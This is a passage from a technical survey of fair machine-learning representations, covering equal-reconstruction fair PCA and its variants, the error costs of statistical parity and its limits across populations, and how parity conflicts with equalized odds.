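Samadi and colleagues reject the obvious approach of minimizing the larger of the two groups' errors, because some groups are harder to compress than others. Suppose one group lies on a line and the other forms a round cloud. Every one-dimensional projection gives the cloud the same error, so minimizing the larger error gives no reason to choose the line, even though projecting onto it would reduce the first group's error without increasing the second's.

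They instead measure what each group loses by sharing a projection. Let $S_a$ be the average of $xx^\top$ in group a, after centring the whole dataset, and let $c_a$ be the sum of its k largest eigenvalues, which is the most variance that any k components can keep for that group. Under a shared projection $\Pi = UU^\top$, the group's loss is

$$L_a(\Pi) = c_a - \langle S_a, \Pi \rangle .$$

A group's loss is its average reconstruction error under the shared projection Π minus its average error under the best k-dimensional projection for that group alone. Equal-reconstruction PCA minimizes the largest loss across groups. A separate projection for each group would reduce every loss to zero, but Samadi and colleagues rule this out because using different models for different populations raises legal and ethical concerns.

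With two groups, the best projection always gives both the same loss. Suppose women had a strictly larger loss than men at the optimum. Their loss would still be larger after any sufficiently small rotation of the subspace, so no such rotation could reduce their error. But in PCA, a projection that no small rotation can improve is optimal, so this one would be the best projection for women and their loss would be zero. Men's loss would then have to be negative, which is impossible. With three or more groups, the losses at the optimum can differ.

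### The algorithm and its extra dimension

The loss is linear in Π, so the trace relaxation works better here than it did for the covariance constraint in parity fair PCA. The algorithm for two groups has four steps:

1. Run PCA on each group separately to find $c_0$ and $c_1$.
2. Minimize the larger loss over all symmetric matrices Π with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a trace of at most k. This is a semidefinite program.
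3. Keep the eigenvectors of the solution, but choose new eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ with a linear program that has the same objective and limits. Take a solution at a corner of the permitted region.
4. Multiply each person's component along the jth eigenvector by $1 - \sqrt{1 - \lambda_j}$.

At a corner, at most two eigenvalues lie strictly between 0 and 1, and if there are two, they add up to 1. The result therefore uses either k directions in full, or k − 1 in full and two in part, for a total of k + 1 dimensions. The last step is necessary because multiplying a component by s leaves a share $(1-s)^2$ of its variance as error, while the linear program uses a share of $1 - \lambda_j$. The largest loss is no greater than that of the best k-dimensional projection.

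For m groups, this argument allows up to m − 1 extra dimensions. The rank bound that Tantipongpipat and colleagues later proved for linear constraints reduces this number to zero for two groups and three for ten groups. They also studied a variant that maximizes the smallest variance kept for any group, and proved it NP-hard when the number of groups is unlimited, even when only one component is kept. This variant can be more stable than ordinary PCA. If two groups vary along different axes by almost the same amount, ordinary PCA keeps the axis with slightly more variance in the sample, so a new sample can change which group keeps more variance. In their simulation, the fair variant gave both groups the same variance every time.

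General-purpose solvers for the semidefinite program are too slow for data with many features. Samadi and colleagues therefore used an approximation that repeatedly runs ordinary PCA on a weighted mixture of the groups and gives more weight to the group with the larger loss. It usually needed 10 to 20 rounds. However, Kleindessner and colleagues found that the approximation can return many more dimensions than the user requested.

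On the face images, ordinary PCA gave women a much larger loss than men. The fair version gave both groups a loss roughly midway between those two, so reconstructions of women's faces improved and those of men's got worse. Credit card data showed the same tradeoff between people with more and less education.

### Why neither criterion implies the other

A representation can satisfy statistical parity even if reconstruction errors differ between groups. In an invented example, two equally large groups have normally distributed, uncorrelated features with mean zero. Both groups have variance 10 on the first axis, but on the second axis the variance is 1 in one group and 9 in the other. PCA with one component keeps only the first axis. The groups have identical distributions on that axis, so no rule based on Z can have a parity gap, but the mean squared reconstruction error is 1 in the first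 group and 9 in the second.

This projection also meets Samadi and colleagues' criterion, because the first axis is the best one for each group alone and both losses are therefore zero. If the 9 becomes 15, ordinary PCA still keeps the first axis and parity still holds. But the second axis would now reduce the second group's error from 15 to 10, so the losses are 0 and 5. Equal-reconstruction PCA tilts the projection about 37 degrees towards the second axis, which gives both groups a loss of 3.2.

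The tilt also makes the groups distinguishable. Their variances after projection are 6.8 and 11.8, so a rule that picks everyone more than 3 units from zero selects 25 percent of the first group and 38 percent of the second. Equalizing the losses has created a parity gap of 13 percentage points where ordinary PCA had none.

Equal errors don't imply parity either. Suppose both groups have variance 10 on the first axis and 1 on the second, but their means on the first axis are 10 and −10. Keeping only the first axis gives both groups an error of 1 and a loss of zero. Yet a cut-off at zero on that axis correctly identifies the group for 99.9 percent of people. Parity fair PCA would have to discard the first axis, and with it 99 percent of the total variance.

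Kleindessner and colleagues call the two criteria "incomparable", but they tested the method of Samadi and colleagues after a reviewer asked for a comparison. Each cell in the table gives the parity gap after ordinary PCA, Kleindessner and colleagues' parity-based fair PCA, and equal-reconstruction PCA, in that order.

| Dataset and components | Linear SVM | Gaussian-kernel SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 | 0.20 / 0.02 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.06 / 0.14 |
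| Adult, 10 | 0.18 / 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.18 |
| German credit, 10 | 0.15 / 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.10 |
| COMPAS, 10 | 0.18 / 0.05 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.16 / 0.21 |

With linear classifiers, equal-reconstruction PCA left gaps two to six times as large as parity fair PCA did. With the kernel classifier and ten components, the difference was small on Adult and reversed on German credit. The reversal probably means little, because this classifier's accuracy on German credit was suspiciously high. The representations may also have differed in size because of the problem with extra dimensions.

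### Different harms

Samadi and colleagues use the researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between allocative harms, which concern the goods and opportunities people receive, and representational harms, which concern how people are portrayed. Statistical parity addresses allocative harms, such as an insurer charging older customers more because of their activity patterns, while equal reconstruction error addresses representational harms. For example, medical researchers often use PCA to explore data before they have a hypothesis. If PCA reconstructs one group's records less accurately, they may overlook patterns that matter for that group's health.

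The insurer could satisfy equal reconstruction and still sort customers by age, because the criterion only requires its summaries of older and younger customers' habits to be similarly accurate. A summary made under a statistical parity constraint could hide age completely but describe older customers' habits very badly.

Even for representational harms, squared error is an imperfect measure, because a direction with little variance may be the one that reveals a disease. The loss also depends on scale. If one group's measurements have twice the standard deviation of another's in every direction, the same projection gives it four times the loss. Minimizing the largest loss therefore tends to favour more variable groups, unless the analyst first standardizes the data within each group.

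### Adding one component at a time

With ordinary PCA, the best three-dimensional projection contains the best two-dimensional one, so an analyst who wants fewer numbers can drop the last component. Equal-reconstruction PCA lacks this property, and a different k can change every direction. Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025), in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time*, restore it by choosing the components in sequence. The first is the unit vector v that minimizes

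$$\max_a \big( \lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_a) - v^\top \Sigma_a v \big),$$

where $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance matrix of group a and $\lambda_{\max}$, its largest eigenvalue, is the variance along that group's own best direction. The method then removes v from everyone's data and repeats the search on what is left.

For two groups, each component is the leading eigenvector of a weighted average of the two covariance matrices. The algorithm only has to find one weight, chosen so that both groups have the same loss. For three or more groups, the method is a heuristic and does not guarantee equal loss.

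The sum of these losses can differ considerably from the loss that Samadi and colleagues use. Suppose two groups have variances of 4 and 1 on the first axis and 1 and 4 on the second. The first fair component lies at 45 degrees and keeps 2.5 units of variance for each group, a loss of 1.5. The second component keeps the remaining variance, so the reconstruction is perfect and Samadi and colleagues' loss is zero, but the summed loss is still 1.5. Matakos and colleagues acknowledge that nested components are generally incompatible with equal losses in the original sense.

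They tested one to eight components on ten dataset configurations. Eight had two groups and the other two had more. With eight components, their method took at most 2.5 seconds. On a set of juvenile recidivism records from Catalonia, it took 1.3 seconds, while the semidefinite method of Tantipongpipat and colleagues took 358 seconds. The semidefinite method was faster only on the credit card data.

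Matakos and colleagues also report that their components often matched or beat the semidefinite method on the original loss, which that method is designed to minimize. This may be partly because, for smaller numbers of components, they appear to have used the leading directions of a semidefinite solution computed for a larger number instead of optimizing for the smaller one.

### A penalty on the largest loss

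*Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, from November 2026, minimizes R + λB, where R is a weighted average of the groups' reconstruction errors and B is the largest loss of any group relative to its own best projection. The weight λ controls how strongly the method favors equal reconstruction. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary PCA, and a very large λ gives the criterion of Samadi and colleagues.

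The main theoretical result is that small reductions in the largest loss barely raise the average error. For small λ, the largest loss falls by about 2ζλ while the average error rises by only about ζλ², where ζ is a number that depends on the data. Reducing the largest loss by g therefore raises the average error by about g²/(4ζ), so a reduction half as large raises it by a quarter as much. The paper also proves that if ζ is zero, ordinary PCA remains optimal until λ reaches some threshold.

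The earlier example with variances of 1 and 15 on the second axis has ζ = 0. For λ below 0.4, the best projection is the first axis. Just above 0.4, it jumps to the 37-degree tilt, which lowers the largest loss from 5 to 3.2 and raises the average error from 8 to 8.7. In such a case, even the first reductions in the largest loss do not come with a disproportionately small increase in average error.

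The paper applies the method to accelerometer readings from NHANES, the US health survey that also supplied the insurer's activity data. It describes each of 6,055 people by 288 averages, one for every five minutes of the day, and compresses these to two components. Four age groups have equal weight in R. For each of 30 random splits, the paper fits the projection on 80 percent of the people and tests it on the rest. The table gives the median test losses.

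| Age group | Ordinary PCA | Penalized PCA, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–17 | 291 | 237 |
| 18–39 | 151 | 179 |
| 40–64 | 85 | 108 |
| 65 and over | 132 | 150 |

With λ = 0.1, the largest loss fell by a median of 18.5 percent, and the average error rose by only 0.053 percent. Doubling λ to 0.2 reduced the largest loss by 24.8 percent but raised the average error almost three times as much. Doubling λ again hardly reduced the largest loss any further.

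Reconstruction improved for the youngest group and worsened for the other three. Whether this is fairer depends on how much priority the worst-off group deserves. The youngest group also had the most variable activity for much of the day, so its large loss may partly reflect scale. Because the method centres each age group separately, differences in average activity do not affect the projection. Children were more active than adults during the day, and the method does not prevent the two components from revealing this.

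### Searching for badly served groups

All of these methods need to know who belongs to which group. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (KM and Jain, 2026) instead searches for the division of a dataset into two groups that gives the largest difference in average loss. Its algorithm starts with two small random groups and assigns everyone else one by one. It then makes 15 passes through the data, moving a person to the other group whenever this widens the difference.

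They applied it to 2,000 student records with 36 features, compressed to nine components. The search found a group of 1,258 students with a loss of 0.06 and a group of 742 with a loss of 5.46. Daytime or evening attendance, course and gender distinguished the two groups most. When KM and Jain used these groups for equal-reconstruction PCA, the difference in loss fell from 5.40 to 0.29. The smaller group's loss dropped to 1.48, but the larger group's rose to 1.77.

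These last figures cannot all be losses as Samadi and colleagues define them. Ordinary PCA minimizes the total error, and a group's own best error does not depend on the shared projection, so no other nine-dimensional projection can lower the average loss over all students. Yet in these figures the average falls from 2.06 to 1.66. The search used a different measure, the squared distance between a group's shared reconstruction and its own best one, which may explain the discrepancy.

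It is also unclear whether the search finds real subgroups. Across 30 random starts, the groups from any two runs typically had a Jaccard similarity of 0.55, meaning that 55 percent of the students in at least one of the groups were in both. Two random groups of 1,258 students would score about 0.46. KM and Jain did not run the search on data without subgroups, where it would also find some division with unequal losses.

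The features in this experiment contained information about the label Y, because KM and Jain replaced each category, such as a course, with the graduation rate of its students. The division found by the search may therefore partly reflect which students tend to graduate.

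## What parity costs, and where its guarantee ends

If a data owner achieves statistical parity, every decision based on Z approves all groups at the same rate. But when the groups' base rates differ, decisions that satisfy parity must be wrong about some people. The guarantee also covers only the population on which the data owner fitted Z, so it can fail when different people apply.

### Why parity forces errors

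Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the base rates of two groups, and let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be their error rates, meaning the share of each group for whom the decision $\hat Y$ differs from the outcome Y. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that every decision rule with exact parity satisfies

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge \lvert \pi_0 - \pi_1 \rvert .$$

The proof starts within one group. If 50 percent of a group would repay a loan and the bank approves 20 percent, at least 30 percent of the group must get the wrong decision. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its approval rate. Under parity, both groups have the same approval rate q, so

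$$\lvert \pi_0 - \pi_1 \rvert \le \lvert \pi_0 - q \rvert + \lvert q - \pi_1 \rvert \le e_0 + e_1 .$$

If the approval rates differ by a parity gap g, the same argument gives $e_0 + e_1 \ge \lvert \pi_0 - \pi_1 \rvert - g$. No decision based on Z can have a gap above the total variation distance between the groups, so the bound also holds with that distance in place of g. If the base rates differ by 30 points and the data owner reduces the distance to 5 points, the two error rates add up to at least 25 points for every later user.

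Suppose 50 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second would repay a loan, and the bank can rank the applicants in each group perfectly. It approves the same share of each group, starting with the most qualified. Each cell in the table gives the first group's figure and then the second's.

| Share approved in both groups | Error rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
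| 20% | 30%, 0% | 40%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| 35% | 15%, 15% | 70%, 100% | 0%, 19% |
| 50% | 0%, 30% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 38% |

The two groups' error rates add up to 30 points in every row, and no rule with exact parity can have a lower sum. But the theorem doesn't determine which group has the errors. A bank that wants the highest overall accuracy will approve both groups at the larger group's base rate. If the first group makes up 90 percent of applicants, approving 50 percent gives an overall error of 3 percent, while approving 20 percent gives 27 percent. At 50 percent, all the errors fall on the smaller group, where the bank lends to 38 percent of the people who would default. If the first group is the smaller one, the bank will approve 20 percent and refuse three fifths of that group's qualified applicants.

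In the journal version of their paper, Zhao and Gordon (2022) construct a randomized rule that reaches the minimum for two groups, given the best possible classifier for each. With more than two groups there is no simple formula, but a linear program can compute the bound. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, extends the result to numerical outcomes, and the simplest case has the same proof. If older customers cost an insurer $3,000 a year on average and younger ones $1,000, and the insurer's predictions have the same average in both groups, the two groups' average absolute errors add to at least $2,000.

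All these results assume the labels Y are correct. If the labels reflect past discrimination, as they did in the St George's admissions data, a decision that differs from them is not necessarily a mistake.

### The cost on Adult

Zhao and Gordon tested the theorem on the Adult census records, where 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earned over $50,000. They trained a neural network to predict income and added an adversary trained to recover sex from the network's last hidden layer. The table shows the results as they gave the adversary more weight. The lower bound is the base-rate difference of 19.7 points minus the measured parity gap. All values are in percentage points.

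| Adversary's weight | Parity gap | Lower bound on summed errors | Actual summed errors | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 0.8 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.0 | 11.2 |

Up to a weight of 5, the gap fell by almost 16 points, while the summed errors rose by only 2. Income is hard to predict from these records, so the network already made many more errors than the bound requires, and it could shift some of them between groups instead of adding new ones. The heaviest weight added another 6.5 points of error but barely reduced the gap. The theorem doesn't explain that increase, which probably came from the adversary destroying useful information. Zhao and Gordon call the results consistent with their theory, but this is a weak test because the errors were never close to the bound.

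### Equal accuracy, if base rates are similar

Zhao and Gordon also prove a more favourable result, on when fair representations lead to similar error rates. Let $h_a^*$ be the best rule for predicting Y from Z in group a, and let $n_a$ be the error rate that remains even with this rule. Then every decision rule based on Z satisfies

$$\lvert e_0 - e_1 \rvert \le n_0 + n_1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) + \min_a P\big(h_0^*(Z) \ne h_1^*(Z) \mid A = a\big).$$

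A fair representation makes the total variation term small. The two groups' error rates are then guaranteed to be close if Z predicts Y almost perfectly and the best prediction rules for the groups nearly always agree.

These conditions are hard to meet when base rates differ. The inequality covers every rule, including one that rejects everyone. That rule's error rate in each group equals the group's base rate, so the right-hand side is always at least $\lvert \pi_0 - \pi_1 \rvert$. With base rates of 50 and 20 percent, the theorem allows a 30-point gap in error rates, and the bank that approves 20 percent of each group has exactly this gap. The theorem can therefore guarantee nearly equal accuracy only when base rates are nearly equal, which is also when parity need not reduce accuracy.

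On Adult, the difference in error rates hardly changed (see the last column of the table), though Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing. One reviewer of their paper remarked that an extra row of results continued the pattern for error but not for equal accuracy (NeurIPS, 2019).

### Allowing some leakage

Exact parity can also cost far more than Zhao and Gordon's minimum. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, describe a case in which it leaves nothing useful in Z. In a simple version, X is a single yes-or-no feature, which 70 percent of the group with A = 1 and 40 percent of the other group have. The encoder receives only X. For any set S of representations,

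$$P(Z \in S \mid A = 1) - P(Z \in S \mid A = 0) = 0.3\,\big[P(Z \in S \mid X = 1) - P(Z \in S \mid X = 0)\big].$$

If Z is independent of A, the left-hand side is zero for every S, so the right-hand side is zero too. Z then contains no information about X and cannot help predict Y. This happens even if the base rates are equal and Zhao and Gordon's lower bound is zero. But the general version of the argument requires as many groups as X has possible values, so it does not apply to two groups and a long list of features. An encoder that also receives A can sometimes avoid the problem by treating the same X differently in each group.

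Zamani and colleagues propose limiting leakage instead of eliminating it. In this report's letters, they look for the Z with the most information about Y, subject to $I(Z; A) \le \varepsilon$ and a limit r on I(Z; X), which forces compression. They prove that

$$I(Z; Y) \le \min\{H(Y \mid A) + \varepsilon,\; H(Y \mid X) + r\}.$$

The part with ε follows because Z cannot contain more information about Y than about A and Y together. The information about both is I(Z; A), which is at most ε, plus the information Z contains about Y once A is known, which is at most H(Y | A). Each extra unit of permitted leakage raises this bound on useful information by one unit. When Y determines A and the compression limit is loose enough, their design reaches the bound.

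How much a small ε helps depends on the data. In the one-feature example, allowing a parity gap of 3 points lets the distributions of Z for people with and without the feature differ by only 10 points. A small ε can also look stricter than it is. Zamani and colleagues use ε = 0.1 in their numerical examples, but a rule that approves 68 percent of one group and 32 percent of an equally large one leaks only 0.1 bits.

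Their design assumes that the data owner knows the task and the joint distribution of A, X and Y, and it lets the encoder use Y. That could suit an owner who releases records with known outcomes, but a bank could not compute Z for a new applicant because it doesn't yet know whether the person will repay. The result therefore shows how much bounded parity could gain in principle, but it doesn't provide a method for the insurer with unlabeled activity data.

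### A guarantee for one population

Zemel and colleagues hoped that later users could apply any classification algorithm to a fair representation and get a fair classifier. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no fixed representation can guarantee this for every population unless it gives everyone the same Z.

Any decision rule that approves some people and rejects others must approve someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If it approved everyone in both groups, for instance, it would reject nobody. In a population where half the people are copies of the first person and half are copies of the second, the rule approves all of one group and none of the other, a parity gap of 100 points. Such a rule exists for any Z that takes at least two values.

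That population is extreme, but ordinary changes in who applies can also break parity. Lechner and colleagues give the example of university admissions, where applicants differ between universities, programmes and years. Suppose a data owner fits Z on all of a university's applicants, and Z = 1 means a strong record in mathematics. The figures below are invented.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
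| of whom Z = 1 | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| Applicants to engineering | 100 | 400 |
| of whom Z = 1 | 80 (80%) | 200 (50%) |

Across the whole university, Z is independent of sex, so no rule based on Z has a parity gap. In this example, women with weaker records in mathematics rarely apply to engineering, while many men with similar records do. If the engineering programme admits every applicant with Z = 1, it admits 80 percent of the female applicants and 50 percent of the male applicants, a gap of 30 points, although nobody's features or representation changed.

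Another of their examples is less convincing. A training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, while a local bank branch has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Lechner and colleagues argue that the ratio 80/37 is the relevant one for fairness and that the designer of the representation doesn't know it. But parity compares approval rates within groups, so changing the groups' relative sizes cannot break it if the distribution of Z in each group stays the same. At a branch this small, however, the approval rates can differ by chance. If each applicant has a 50 percent chance of approval, the two groups' rates will typically differ by about 8 points.

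As Lechner and colleagues accept, the guarantee holds for the population on which the data owner fitted Z, apart from sampling error. It covers any number of tasks there, because parity doesn't depend on Y. It also holds among applicants if people with the same Z are equally likely to apply whatever their group, because the groups' distributions of Z then remain equal. The engineering programme doesn't meet this condition, because half of the men with Z = 1 applied but only a fifth of the women with Z = 1 did.

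Lechner and colleagues leave open how a guarantee weakens as populations become less similar. For parity, the triangle inequality gives a simple answer. If $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are the distributions of Z among a new population's two groups, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(Q_0, Q_1) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) + \mathrm{TV}(P_0, Q_0) + \mathrm{TV}(P_1, Q_1).$$

For the engineering applicants, this limits the gap to 0 + 40 + 10 = 50 points. The data owner cannot calculate this limit in advance without knowing who will apply, but a user who records A can compare $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ directly. An organization that relies on a fair representation should therefore repeat the leakage test on its own applicants.

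### Parity and equalized odds together

In the example with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, the bank met parity in every row of the table, but in each row the two groups had different true positive rates, different false positive rates or both. Better predictions could not have prevented this. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work out when a rule can satisfy both criteria. Under equalized odds, the groups share one true positive rate (TPR) and one false positive rate (FPR). Each group's approval rate is $\pi_a\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1 - \pi_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$, so

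$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1) = (\pi_0 - \pi_1)(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}).$$

The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. If TPR = FPR, the bank approves people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate, so its decisions are no better than random at picking out those who would repay.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that selects mortgage applications for closer review. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 would repay on time, compared with 200 of 2,000 young workers. Each cell gives the figure for experienced workers, then the figure for young workers.

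| Rule | Selected | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equalized odds | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Parity | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |

The last rule satisfies parity and equal opportunity, which can both hold even when base rates differ. It fails equalized odds because, among applicants who would not repay, the bank selects young workers more than twice as often as experienced ones.

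The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for checking whether profiling discriminates. It compares each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population, which is equivalent to testing for parity. Auditors like this test because they can apply it without Y. But a system can pass it while making more errors about one group, or fail it despite equal error rates. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, therefore recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on parity.

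This advice assumes that the base rates can be estimated from reliable labels. A bank learns whether applicants repay only by lending to them, so it may have no labels for those it rejected. In hiring, the labels may record earlier managers' opinions instead of how well people would have done the job.

### Several criteria for unknown tasks

A data owner who doesn't know the later tasks might still want to promise more than parity, such as equalized odds. Lechner and colleagues prove that this promise fails even if the population doesn't change. If Z allows perfect predictions of both $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, two outcomes that are neither identical nor exact opposites, a user whose task is to predict $Y_1$ could base decisions on $Y_2$ instead. Those decisions satisfy equalized odds only if the groups have equal rates of $Y_2$ among people with the same $Y_1$. For a user whose task is to predict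 $Y_2$, the groups must likewise have equal rates of $Y_1$ among people with the same $Y_2$. Together, these conditions force both groups to have the same mix of the two outcomes, and so the same base rates.

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, look for approximate guarantees instead. They consider seven criteria: parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, the average of those last two gaps, and three measures of calibration, which check whether a score means the same thing in each group. Their guarantees depend on two properties of Z:

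$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) \le \alpha, \qquad 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P^0, P^1) \le \beta,$$

where $P^0$ and $P^1$ are the distributions of Z among people with Y = 0 and Y = 1. A small α means that Z reveals little about A, and a small β means that it predicts Y well. Given α, β, the base rates and the group sizes, a linear program computes the worst possible violation of each criterion other than parity, for which α is already the limit.

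If α and β are both zero, all seven criteria hold exactly. But Z then determines Y and has the same distribution in both groups, so their base rates must be equal. When they differ, Shen and colleagues prove a tradeoff that simplifies to

$$\beta \ge \rho^2 \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\lvert \pi_0 - \pi_1 \rvert}\right),$$

where ρ is the correlation between A and Y. For equally large groups with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, exact independence requires β to be at least 0.10. The true minimum in this case is 0.23, so the inequality understates the cost.

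Shen and colleagues also trained representations without labels, using reconstruction and an MMD penalty. They measured results by balanced accuracy, which is 50 percent for guessing. On Adult, with the stronger of two settings, a probe's balanced accuracy in predicting sex fell from 84.6 percent with reconstruction alone to 57.3 percent. Balanced accuracy in predicting income fell from 81.1 to 68.1 percent. The parity gap fell from 17.7 to 2.9 points, well within its guaranteed limit of 14.6. The difference in true positive rates was only 3.8 points, but its guaranteed limit was 100 points, the largest difference possible.

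The same experiment included the variational fair autoencoder trained without labels, although its designers had warned against training it this way when A and Y are correlated. Balanced accuracy was 72.7 percent for income and 74.5 percent for sex, and the parity gap was 14.5 points. The model lost some information about income and still retained a good deal about sex, though the results varied widely between runs.

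The guarantees were more useful when A and Y were unrelated. One test used images of objects, with colour as the protected attribute and shape, size and background independent of it. The guaranteed upper limits on the difference in true positive rates ranged from 11 to 34 points, while the measured differences were at most 1.2 points.

These limits all depend on a probe's estimate of α, so a weak probe makes them too optimistic. In Shen and colleagues' test on face images, logistic regression predicted gender with 52.6 percent balanced accuracy, which would put α at about 0.05. An SVM reached 75.7 percent on the same representation, so α was at least 0.51.

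Shen and colleagues present their work as a complement to the impossibility results of Lechner and colleagues, and assume that the population does not change. They acknowledge that later decisions can still be unfair when β is large for a task, but argue that people are unlikely to use such inaccurate predictions. This argument is reasonable for a user who wants accuracy, but not for one who wants to discriminate, and organizations do sometimes use weak predictors. The data owner also cannot calculate β for an unknown task, because the calculation requires Y. A later user with labels would have to calculate β to know whether the guarantee is useful.

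## Unfair outcomes that statistical parity allows

Statistical parity can hold even when the decision maker picks the wrong people, and Dwork and colleagues give three examples. A representation Z that is independent of A would prevent some of these harms, but not all.

### Picking the wrong people

In one example, the more talented members of a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the rest of the population does the opposite. An organization that doesn't know this recruits from finance. Suppose half of each group works in each field, and Z records only the field. Z is then independent of A, so hiring everyone in finance gives a parity gap of zero. But the organization hires the more talented half of the majority and the less talented half of the minority.

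Hiding A makes this mistake harder to correct. An organization that knew A could recruit from finance in one group and from engineering in the other, which also satisfies parity. An encoder that receives A, like that of the variational fair autoencoder, could solve the problem by recording whether people chose the field that talented members of their own group choose. This code is independent of A, as is one that records the field itself. But a decoder that receives A can recover the field from either code, so training without labels does not favor the useful one.

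A firm can also deliberately hire unqualified members of a group so that their poor results will justify discriminating against the group later. A careless firm can build the same bad record by choosing members of the group at random. Dwork and colleagues mention employers who are audited on how many minority candidates they interview, and who take less care to invite the strongest of those candidates.

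An independent Z helps here if the firm has no other information, because a firm that cannot tell the groups apart cannot apply a different standard to each. But most employers eventually learn a candidate's sex or race. Z may also predict performance well for one group and badly for the other. An ordinary hiring rule then selects qualified people from one group and nearly random people from the other, even if nobody intends it. Independence allows this because it doesn't require Z to describe both groups equally well.

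Statistical parity for a group can still allow a company to exclude part of that group. Suppose HIV status is the protected attribute, and 100 of 1,000 HIV-positive people have AIDS. Let Z be 1 for those 100 and for a random 10 percent of HIV-negative people, and 0 for everyone else. Z is independent of HIV status, yet a company that turns away everyone with Z = 1 turns away everyone with AIDS. Dwork and colleagues write that this would sacrifice only a small amount of HIV-negative business, but that is true only if the subset is a small part of the group. To exclude a subset that makes up a share s of the group, a rule based on Z must also exclude at least a share s of people outside the group. Independence therefore does less to deter a company from excluding small subsets than large ones. A data owner can protect a subset by adding it to the protected attributes, but must identify it before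 training.

People's responses can also reveal A after the decision. An advertiser could show an advertisement to 1,000 people from each group, choosing people likely to be interested from the first group and people unlikely to be interested from the second. If 200 people from the first group click and only 10 from the second, a person who clicked has a 95 percent chance of being from the first group. This targeting is harder for an advertiser who sees only Z, but people with the same z can still respond differently depending on their group, and using Z does not prevent that.

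### How removing A can create a new gap

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) raise the more general objection that making Z independent of A can introduce new unfairness.

Suppose that among people with the same Y, Z has the same distribution in both groups. Any rule based only on Z then satisfies equalized odds. If the base rates differ, the groups' overall distributions of Z still differ, because a larger share of one group has Y = 1. To remove this difference, the encoder has to represent people with the same Y differently depending on their group. The groups' error rates, which were equal, then become unequal.

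In a leakage test, a probe may recover the protected attribute A from the representation Z only because Z predicts a disease that is more common in one group. Such leakage permits a parity gap, but it doesn't show that the model makes more mistakes about one group.

Parikh and colleagues tested the argument on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, with sex or race as A (racial composition for the crime data). They compared an ordinary classifier with two versions of fair normalizing flows, a method that makes the groups' distributions of Z more similar during training. One version aligns the distributions overall, and the other aligns them separately for each value of Y.

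The researchers also widened the differences in base rates by deleting half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. In the Dutch census data, where Y is a high-level occupation, this lowered women's base rate from 33 to 20 percent, compared with 62 percent for men. Each cell in the table gives the result for the ordinary classifier, then with Z aligned overall, then with Z aligned for each value of Y. The gaps are in percentage points, and the equalized odds gap measures how much the groups differ in their true and false positive rates.

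| Task | AUC for Y | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 40 / 4 / 17 | 28 / 40 / 8 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 30 / 1 / 27 | 5 / 31 / 3 |
| Neighbourhood crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 43 / 5 / 40 | 20 / 28 / 28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 7 / 1 / 4 | 8 / 14 / 1 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 21 / 2 / 10 | 15 / 11 / 4 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 15 / 1 / 5 | 10 / 5 / 2 |
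| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 13 / 1 / 4 | 9 / 5 / 1 |

The Dutch data fit the argument best. The ordinary classifier nearly satisfied equalized odds, with a gap of 5 points, but overall alignment raised the gap to 31 points. After alignment, a probe for sex had an AUC of only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, but among people with the same Y its AUC was 0.79, slightly higher than before alignment.

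Some of the lost accuracy on these data came from the method. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the classifier's final score, the parity gap was equally small and the AUC was 0.81 instead of 0.71. The equalized odds gap was still 26 points, so most of the new gap comes from parity.

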